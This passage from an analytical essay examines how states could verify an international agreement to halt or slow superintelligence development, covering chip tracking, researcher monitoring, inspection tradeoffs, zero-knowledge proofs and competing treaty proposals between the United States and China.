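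But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A hundred interviewers who each saw one person a week could meet all 5,000 researchers about once a year. Covering the conference attendees at the same rate would take 1,400 interviewers. The next important discovery could come from a student rather than an experienced person at a leading company, so watching only the smaller group could miss it. The lists would also gradually go out of date as new people learned the field.

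Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations doing research close to what is prohibited. Inspectors would have reason to ask questions if an expert left a university for an employer that nobody could identify. A researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence might discourage the researcher from revealing a state project.

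States could also reward people for staying in permitted work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and the draft cites it as a precedent. AI researchers would cost more to keep because many could earn very high salaries elsewhere.

Scher admits that verifying a ban on research "looks pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points. He helped draft the plan, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

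The method gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. If they did nine tenths of the work on a project that would otherwise need 200 people, 20 might be enough. If each person had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project within a year, the probability of at least one report would fall from 63 to 10 per cent. The project could also select 20 people for loyalty more carefully than 200. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, although it also grows with the importance of what they know. Even on a small team, someone might report the project because they thought it could kill everyone.

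AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so inspectors could go back to looking for chips. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s could produce about 32,000 tokens a second. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, but even a tenth of that speed would give more than 3,000 tokens a second, faster than a large research department could type. Writing quickly doesn't guarantee good research, and many ideas would still need testing on larger clusters. But if a model were good enough to make discoveries without much testing, there would be no large staff or large site for inspectors to find.

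Watching people is therefore most useful while human experts are scarce and AI systems still depend on them. Governments that expect to rely on this monitoring would have to stop AI development before AI systems can replace those experts.

### Whether to act before hidden stocks grow

Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for starting to count chips soon. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they recognise what superintelligence could mean for their power. The number of chips inspectors must trace also grows every year. If inspectors always missed 1.5 per cent of chips, doubling the world's stock would raise the number missed from about 300,000 to 600,000.

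One objection is that the chips hidden today will soon be a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Each view can be right under a different agreement. Under MIRI's ban, no one else would be making progress, so a hidden project with 300,000 chips could get ahead even if it worked slowly. Under Plan A, the United States and China would continue to train better models at monitored sites, and a hidden project would have to overtake them with far fewer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years. But Plan A also includes a pause of about a decade from the mid-2030s. The monitored projects would then stop getting further ahead, so the number of hidden chips would matter more.

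The post also acknowledges that the plan stops working once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. According to the post, this is probably a few decades away. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, reaching a given ability will take about 59,000 times less hardware after ten years, even without better chips. The time may therefore be much shorter unless governments also slow down research.

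Both governments could count chips before deciding what the chips may be used for, because factories and sellers already have many of the records. Sceptics have a good argument for waiting to restrict AI, since the devices for checking declared chips are not ready and governments may not yet want restrictions, but this is a weaker argument for waiting to count the chips. An early count might also be more reliable than one made just before a ban, since talks about a ban could give a state a reason to set some chips aside.

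### Open and closed countries

Much of what outsiders know about data centres comes from planning permits, company announcements and local news. Scher notes that American companies often advertise new sites because they want credit for the jobs. China's government has more control over what the press and companies publish, and the 2023 estimate of large data centres probably missed many Chinese ones. An American who exposed a secret project might lose their career or go to prison. A Chinese whistleblower might also fear for relatives, and a promise of asylum would help only those who could leave China.

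The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this worry, since it employed many people but kept much of its work hidden until one of them defected. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions the opposite possibility, that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably discover a secret American project. If both are right, China would detect American cheating sooner than the United States would detect Chinese cheating.

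The difference in openness between China and the United States may be smaller than it looks. C4ADS found restricted chips listed in the Chinese government's purchasing records, and satellites can photograph both countries. The United States has military sites closed to journalists and has kept large programmes secret. China might reasonably doubt that American openness would extend to a project that the US government considered vital to its survival.

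Each side would also have to check how thoroughly the other had searched its own country. If China ordered its citizens to hand in their chips, the United States would want to know whether they had. Scher thinks foreign inspectors might be able to verify some of this, but expects it to be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the problem out of their analysis.

Unequal detection would harm both the country that sees more and the one that sees less. Suppose again that each needs to be 91 per cent confident of the other's restraint. Beijing is 97 per cent sure there is no secret American project, but Washington is only 80 per cent sure about China. Washington therefore restarts its own project, and Beijing, foreseeing this, has reason to restart as well. A closed country would have to admit more inspectors than an open one to give the same assurance, and it may also be less willing to let them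 in.

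## What inspections give away, and evidence that cannot be shown

Even governments that are not cheating have reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspection thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also expose secrets that a rival could use against it, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff.

### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Their argument goes as follows:

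1. Two states would both be better off if one agreed not to arm and the other rewarded it for holding back.
2. The first state will be tempted to arm in secret, so the second needs a good enough chance of catching it.
3. If satellites and spies provide that chance, the two can make an agreement without inspections.
4. If they don't, the first state has to admit inspectors, who will also see other things, such as how it defends its bases.
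5. The more they see, the better the second state would do in a war or a new arms race. Beyond some level of access, it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.
6. An agreement is therefore possible only if the access needed to catch cheating is less than the access that makes the inspected state unsafe.

Suppose that a secret effort to arm has a probability λ of succeeding each month, and that the other side detects an unsuccessful effort with probability τ. Success is worth G to the cheat, the agreement is worth S, and the effort costs k. Leaving aside the lower value of future payoffs, a state complies if

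(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

If G is five times S and k is negligible, τ must be at least 21 per cent for a weapon with a 5 per cent monthly chance of success, and 71 per cent for one with a 15 per cent chance. If any inspections that could catch more than half of such efforts would leave the inspected state open to attack, the two states could ban the slower weapon but not the faster one. Superintelligence would resemble the faster weapon if a single three-month training run could produce it.

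In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would detect a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. But the model assumes that a state can make itself as transparent as necessary by granting access, and that a cheater can make little progress before the other side can react. Neither is certain for AI, since a few researchers with a small cluster might escape even a thorough search.

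The tradeoff helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Warships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on British protection. A country behind in AI might likewise want to hide its weakness, even from inspectors who would find no violation.

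Inspections could endanger Saddam Hussein as well as embarrass Iraq. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how to get past his guards. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup. Coe and Vaynman think that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted them, but avoiding war would also have required Washington to believe the results.

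An AI inspection could give away even more. Someone who learned how a data centre gets its power and cooling would know how to disable it. The training code would help a rival build better models. An inspector might also be able to steal a trained model by copying it, which isn't possible with a missile. Baker and colleagues therefore define confidential verification as verification that protects models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft.

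### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, but states have managed to limit only some of these technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when a technology is hard to distinguish, and they can do more harm with what they see when it is highly integrated.

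Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

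They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Anti-satellite weapons fell into the same corner in the 1970s, and three rounds of talks on them failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials were unwilling to let Soviet inspectors look closely enough to tell the difference.

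Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They expect any signs of military use to be buried in a system's code, and states to refuse to show that code because so many other weapons and products will depend on similar systems. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which for superintelligence might be too late.

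Katzke and Futerman accept this conclusion for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and they point out that no economy depends on a system nobody has built. They concede that the project would be harder to distinguish if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

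Their point about integration is only partly convincing, because inspectors would visit data centres, and a single data centre may serve hospitals, banks and armies. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters away from the chips that run military AI. The history of rockets suggests that such separation can help. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites, and Washington no longer demanded inspections to tell them apart.

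States can also make a violation easier to recognise by banning harmless activities that resemble it. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made it easier to detect an army acquiring tanks by banning all motor vehicles, but at a great cost to their economies. MIRI's draft agreement takes this approach with large training runs, but inspectors would still have to look inside data centres that do secret work.

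### Checks that answer one question

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States partly escaped the tradeoff. American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. It would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, but reveal no technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

Inspectors who count nuclear warheads have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the warhead was real without revealing anything else about it. In a simple version, a host has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing that number.

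1. The host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two bags, enough to bring each cup up to 100.
2. The inspector decides which bag goes with which cup.
3. The host empties the bags into the cups, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each.

The inspector would have counted 100 whatever the original number was, so the count doesn't reveal it. If one cup had held only 20 marbles, the host would have needed bags of 70 and 80 to bring both cups to 100, and the inspector would have had an even chance of pairing them wrongly and exposing the mismatch. A cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds.

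With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A machine fires them through the warhead at a set of detectors, which would normally record an image of its interior. The host has already loaded the detectors with the negative of that image. If the warhead matches a reference warhead, the neutron counts and the preloaded counts add up to the same total in every detector, and the inspector sees a blank picture. The inspector decides which detectors to use with which warhead, so a host who loaded a fake negative would risk being caught. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in a laboratory that such a system can confirm two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition.

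The inspectors still need a reference warhead that they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. They also cannot use the method to learn anything about warheads that the host keeps hidden.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI

The owner of an AI model could use the same idea to prove that a training run followed the rules without showing anyone the model:

1. The owner gives the inspectors hashes of the model, the data and the code, so it can't change them later.
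2. Software translates the declared calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct, and combines them into polynomials.
3. The inspectors choose a random number, and the owner has to show that the two sides of the combined equation are equal at that number. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values. If the inspectors choose from 10¹⁸ values, a false calculation has at most a one in a trillion chance of passing.
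4. The software mixes random numbers into the owner's answers, so the inspectors learn only that the calculation is correct.

The main difficulty is how much computing power the proofs need. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. An AI chip can do the pass itself in less than a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long. If training were no harder to prove, proving a three-month run on 32,000 chips would take another three months on 32 million chips, more than all the leading AI chips in the world. Newer methods may be much faster. Inspectors could also ask for proofs of only a random sample of segments from the run. If proofs still needed a thousand times as much computing power as the training they cover, proving one segment in 100,000 would take about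 1 per cent of a site's computing power.

Even proofs that were easy to produce would leave gaps. They cover only the calculations that the owner declares, so inspectors would still need compute accounting. The rule being checked must also be precise enough to write as a calculation. An owner could prove that a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, but not that the resulting model is harmless. If inspectors can choose their questions freely, even yes-or-no answers may give away secrets, because 20 of them can single out one possibility among a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

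New ways to monitor from a distance could reduce the need for access, but they don't necessarily avoid the tradeoff. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help states check compliance, but that the same information may give them a military advantage.

### What spies know and cannot say

A state often can't show what its spies have found out about a rival's chips, even though it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show something about its own. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this the disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence could put pressure on a violator, but it could also reveal how the state obtained it. The violator could then change its codes, move its equipment or arrest the source.

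During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won support for its position. In March 1963, the director of the CIA wrote that the disclosures had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries to act, but they kept it secret.

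Good news can be just as hard to share. Suppose an American spy in Beijing reports that China has no secret project, and Washington is now 97 per cent sure of it. Washington cannot explain its confidence without endangering the spy. It could announce that it is satisfied, but it might say the same if it were building superintelligence itself and wanted Beijing to relax. Beijing would therefore be unsure whether Washington still had doubts.

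*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that states may also keep a violation secret to avoid encouraging others to cheat. Other states might cheat because cheating now looks common or because the violation threatens them directly. Carnegie and Carson's study of nuclear proliferation found that American leaders hid violations when they thought they could not reverse them and expected other states to follow. If American leaders discovered a foreign superintelligence project they could not stop, they might keep quiet for the same reason.

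If governments know that violations may go unreported, silence reassures them less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret project, and an intelligence service would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the service always reported what it found, its silence would reduce the chance of a project to about 2 per cent. If it reported only half of what it found, its silence would reduce it only to about 6 per cent.

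### Could an AI inspectorate keep secrets?

Carnegie and Carson think that international organisations can ease the disclosure dilemma by receiving intelligence from states in confidence. The organisation checks the intelligence and acts on it without revealing to the violator where it came from. Its inspectors may then find evidence of their own that they can show to everyone.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) apply this idea to nuclear intelligence. States shared more of it with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it, and undeclared nuclear facilities became less common. Better protection may be only part of the reason, since the agency also gained wider powers of access after the discoveries in Iraq. Acton (2014) likewise concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies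 and inspectorates, but critical to effective verification.

MIRI's draft agreement would make it difficult to act on secret evidence, because the United States and China would both have to approve any challenge inspection. If Washington had to persuade the council that its information about a Chinese site was credible, it would reveal its evidence to Beijing. An independent inspectorate would need the power to order inspections without explaining them to either government.

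The inspectorate could also hide its reasons by visiting other sites at the same time. If it added nine randomly chosen sites to each suspected one, the host could not tell which of the ten had prompted the visits. But the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the inspectorate could follow up only two tips a year there. And if the inspectors found a secret project, the host would know which site had prompted the visits and could start looking for the informer.

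States would still decide which secrets to share with the inspectorate. The United States and China would each have little reason to report their own violations, so the inspectorate would depend on each to inform on the other. Smaller countries without strong intelligence services would have less influence over where it inspected.

Spies would target the inspectorate itself. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may reject an outside inspectorate if it thinks that the inspectors favour its rival or that the rival's agents have joined them, as happened in Iraq. An AI inspectorate could limit the damage by holding only hashes and leaving the models at their owners' sites, but it could not protect the names of informers this way.

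Doubts about the inspectorate also make its public findings less convincing. In the earlier example of yearly inspections, one clean report lowered a government's suspicion of a hidden project from 20 to 4.8 per cent. If the government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival controls the inspectors and would suppress any discovery, the same report lowers its suspicion only to about 10 per cent, which is just too high under the harsher payoffs. Putting officials from both countries on every team would make the inspectors harder to control, but each country would also find it harder to keep its secrets from the other.

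## Proposed international agreements

An agreement on superintelligence has to specify who controls the inspectors and what they may inspect. Control matters because two rivals who share an inspectorate may each suspect it of working for the other. The main proposals differ on both points, and therefore on what a state would learn about its rivals and how soon.

### MIRI's coalition

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt AI development short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include every country, and be the first two members of its governing Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with great power or particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify, for example, because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is Dutch. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council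 small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

The draft also supports efforts by the United States and China to check on each other, so neither would have to rely on this body. Smaller members would know much less about either country and would depend largely on what the coalition told them. This might matter to a government deciding whether to give up its chips.

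The coalition would bring chips under control in four steps:

1. Police and intelligence agencies find the existing chips.
2. Owners move any group of more than 16 H100s into monitored buildings.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, so that none escapes the system.
4. Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Once engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips, inspectors could visit less often and owners could use them for more purposes.

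If all went to plan, each government would know about the other's largest clusters within days of the full agreement taking effect, and about nearly all the rest within two years. But Scher and colleagues propose reaching that agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and other steps to build confidence, and adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has often developed this way. During a slow start, however, the two governments might learn more about each other's declared chips while the number of hidden ones kept growing.

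The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending it:

- Researchers have a record, several years long, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
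- A cautious, globally monitored project is in place to carry out further development.

Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Whether these have been met is a matter of judgement, so the two powers may disagree. A government that expected to lead after the restart would have a reason to declare the conditions met early, and its rival would have a reason to deny it.

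### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposal: the world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, governments could abuse their new powers, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable, and they point out that regulators act against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

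Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems able to solve it may already be dangerous.

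Only the United States would see the loss of its lead in AI as a drawback, and China may see it as the most attractive part of the agreement.

A state that tracks chips, monitors training and interviews researchers could turn those powers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness about how officials use their powers. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise be built soon. If it is decades away, citizens would be surveilled now to guard against a much later danger. Foreign inspectors would also do little to protect a researcher whose own government used the rules to silence them.

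### How the draft could fail

According to Scher and colleagues, the agreement could fail if a country outside it builds superintelligence, or if a member does so in secret. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A strong suspicion is enough for a government to start weighing these risks, and a government that does so is close to racing out of fear again.

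Members could also break the rules openly. Inspections can reveal a violation but can't stop one, and a country with large working data centres could start a forbidden training run soon after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues considered closing the data centres and chip factories altogether. A country would then need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others plenty of time to intervene. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to agree to this.

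Closing everything would leave law-abiding states with no chips to respond with, so a state that had hidden 100,000 chips would be years ahead of everyone else.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes letting AI development continue for years while the United States and China monitor each other's work. It presents the plan as a fictional history in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without action by the two governments. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Lawfare that the team wrote a scenario because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works through how governments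 would carry them out.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the underlying view is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models such agreements, describes a version in which the United States and China make their deal in 2029. They pause in 2035, when AI systems have reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

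*Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, adds an earlier and shorter stop, in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and all new training ceases. Inspectors would probably confirm that chips are running only inference. Training resumes after long negotiations. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes a crude, rushed deal that later develops into a mature system. The central feature is that each country lets the other see all its AI research.

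A government would learn far more under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because it could read the other country's research results and see how close that country was to superintelligence, rather than rely on inspectors looking for signs of forbidden research. A secret discovery at a declared laboratory would become much less likely. Openness would also reduce the transparency-security tradeoff for AI research, since the two countries would have agreed to give up their research secrets. Military secrets in the same data centres would still need protection.

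But research that both countries can read helps whichever is behind. Readers concluded from a critique by the research group Forethought that the plan could empower China, and one asked for a deal that preserved the present balance of power. Openness could also leave the two countries almost level if the agreement collapsed. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race is most dangerous when the rivals know they are close.

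*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a deal can leave both countries better off by lowering the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing either side's share of strategic control. Mutual racing is also stable, so mutual benefit alone does not produce a deal. The paper also finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a state that broke out would need a lead at least as long as a "critical window" to gain a decisive advantage.

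If a violation takes four months to detect, and governments then take two months to decide what to do and three more to restart their own projects, the violator gains nine months. Cheating gains it little if it needs a year's lead to dominate the others, but if six months are enough, each country has a reason to break the agreement before the others do. Fast inspections therefore help only if governments also respond quickly.

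Supporters of Plan A prefer it to a permanent pause, which they call Plan S. According to *Executive summary*, they expect such a pause to collapse within years or decades, and think the danger of a secret project grows the longer it lasts. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. The same calculation applies to Plan A from 2029 onwards. An eleven-year plan has a 57 per cent chance of reaching its end, after which it permits the AI development that Plan S is meant to prevent.

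Plan A would forgo far fewer benefits than a halt. In the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite severe limits on AI and robots, according to a footnote quoted by a reader in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. That figure comes from the project's own economic model, and growth that fast has no precedent in economic history.

The plan would probably also leave home computers alone at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan on this point, says controls would be considered if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then issue a fixed number of tradable permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Such controls would affect far more people than rules for data centres, although owners of redesigned chips might not need to be monitored.

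*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection. It calls the plan half a deal because governments would have full access to each other's research but no procedures for deciding what to do about what they saw. If the United States thought a new model had reached the level at which development should pause, and China disagreed, that access would not settle the dispute. A numerical limit is often a poor measure of danger, but both sides can see when someone has crossed it.

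### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and offers its own. Under its proposal, developers could train models above a certain size only with close supervision. Auditors would examine each model and how its developer guards against theft and manages risk. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

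A state would learn how dangerous the auditors thought its rivals' declared models were, which it could not learn from chip counts or power meters, but it would learn much less about undeclared models. It would also have to trust the auditors. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so China would probably demand a larger role before accepting their verdicts.

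Britain's institute says that tests of a model's abilities can't yet certify that it is safe. The effect of a conditional treaty would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Most projects would go ahead if auditors had to prove danger, but a treaty that required developers to prove safety might stop nearly as much as MIRI's draft does. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests clear enough to persuade officials to intervene, such as a trial of whether AI can help non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to supply evidence of safety.

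Some of these measures could start quickly, because the institutes and several kinds of audit already exist. Agreeing on which models to cover would take longer. Four proposals in the review set their thresholds at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the loosest is 10,000 times the strictest. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while two other researchers suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

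### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect the largest projects. A permanent agency would have its own experts, could report to every member at once, and could get better at its work over the years.

The comparison with the IAEA is less encouraging for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they admit IAEA inspectors only to civilian sites they have offered. An AI agency would have to inspect their most sensitive laboratories, which the IAEA has never done.

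The IAEA also gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, but its members did not approve the Additional Protocol until 1997. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto. A similar AI agency might tell every country that China or the United States had broken the rules, but be unable to act.

Other proposals would give an agency less to inspect. Robert Trager and colleagues have suggested certifying whole countries instead of companies. A state whose regulations fell short would lose access to trade in AI products and chips. Certification would show whether a government supervised its civilian industry properly, but it was not designed to reveal what its armed forces were doing.

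Some proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have states do the dangerous work jointly. Tolga Bilge would reserve training runs above 10²³ operations for an international laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold at 10²⁴. A state whose scientists worked in the laboratory would know what the laboratory was building. The state would still need inspectors to find secret national projects, and trained staff might leave the laboratory to join those projects.

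In 1946, the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, but intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. States setting up an international AI laboratory would face a similar dispute over when American companies had to hand over their best models.

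### Smaller steps and Chinese alternatives

An agreement can also begin with information that states lose little by revealing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the September dialogue produce a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. In a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues likewise look for specific claims that the two countries could learn to check together, and leave a broader agreement for later.

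These steps could start within months, but they would show each government mainly what the other had chosen to tell it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace outside verification, and the same is true of governments' reports. The main benefit of these steps would come later, if officials and scientists who had worked together could agree more quickly on what an inspection had found.

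Sceptics doubt that Beijing wants even this for the stated reasons. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as "low". By contrast, in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. The episode also suggests that after a major security incident, China might close itself off, as it did over COVID-19, instead of sharing what had happened. An incident line might then provide no information when the United States most needed it.

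China has also supported international institutions. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China promoted, was founded on 29 July 2026. China stresses principles such as shared responsibility and human control of AI. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) call for more coordination and "open, inclusive governance". As far as public reporting shows, Beijing has not offered a treaty that would limit AI development or let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres. The mutual checks proposed by Dong, a scholar, come closer to verification, but the proposal is not official.

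The precedents that American writers cite may not reassure Chinese officials. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist describes telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

| Proposal | What a state would learn about others | How soon |
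|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Where chips are and what they run, with weaker evidence about research | Largest clusters within days of the start, most others within two years |
| Plan A | Where chips are, what they run, and the content of declared research | A rough deal in 2029, with fuller openness later |
| Conditional treaty | How auditors rate large declared projects | Some audits soon, others after negotiation |
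| Agency like the IAEA | Whether declarations are correct, and perhaps whether they are complete | Probably years |
| Dialogue and incident line | What the other government chooses to report | Months |

The proposals that could start soonest would reveal least about secret projects, which are what a fearful government most wants to know about.

### When inspectors find a violation

Detecting violations sustains an agreement only if they have consequences. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and allowing members to disrupt a project if those measures fail.

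Sanctions can work against countries that depend on trade with the coalition, but they are harder to use against a country that leads it. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Trump backed down from his trade war after China retaliated effectively. Sanctions may also take effect too slowly to stop a large training run, which can take three months. They would be more useful against slower violations, such as building a secret chip factory.

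A second possibility is for states to retaliate by restarting their own projects. This needs no vote in any council, and the threat might deter a state that hoped to race alone. But the threat is believable only if states would carry it out. In a trust dilemma they would, because each state prefers a joint race to holding back alone. If superintelligence were so dangerous that a state should hold back whatever its rival did, restarting would only add a second reckless project to the first. Governments that fully accepted MIRI's view of the danger would therefore have to rely on sanctions or force.

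Force might stop a small country's project, though the attacker would need to be sure of the target. The invasion of Iraq shows the danger of trusting suspicions over inspectors' reports. A threat of force is much less credible against a nuclear power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging for the United States. A rival that expected to be attacked if inspectors found a violation might also refuse inspections altogether.

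Handling violations between the two leading powers would therefore depend largely on small, early penalties. A state that found an unexplained gap in its rival's chip records could suspend research sharing or demand that more chips be switched off until the missing ones were accounted for. It would not have to prove that the rival was aiming for superintelligence, and either side could reverse the penalty if the gap turned out to be a clerical mistake. The rules would have to set out these responses in advance, since a two-member council could otherwise spend the breakout time arguing.

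### Countries outside the bargain

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral agreement would therefore have to become global fairly soon.

They think most countries would follow the two powers, especially if members received security and access to AI for permitted uses. Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment would hold back the rest, since few countries could quickly replace what the coalition refused to sell them.

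The coalition relies on TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Taiwan's government might not welcome inspectors from a body that China helps to run, and China might object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a member.

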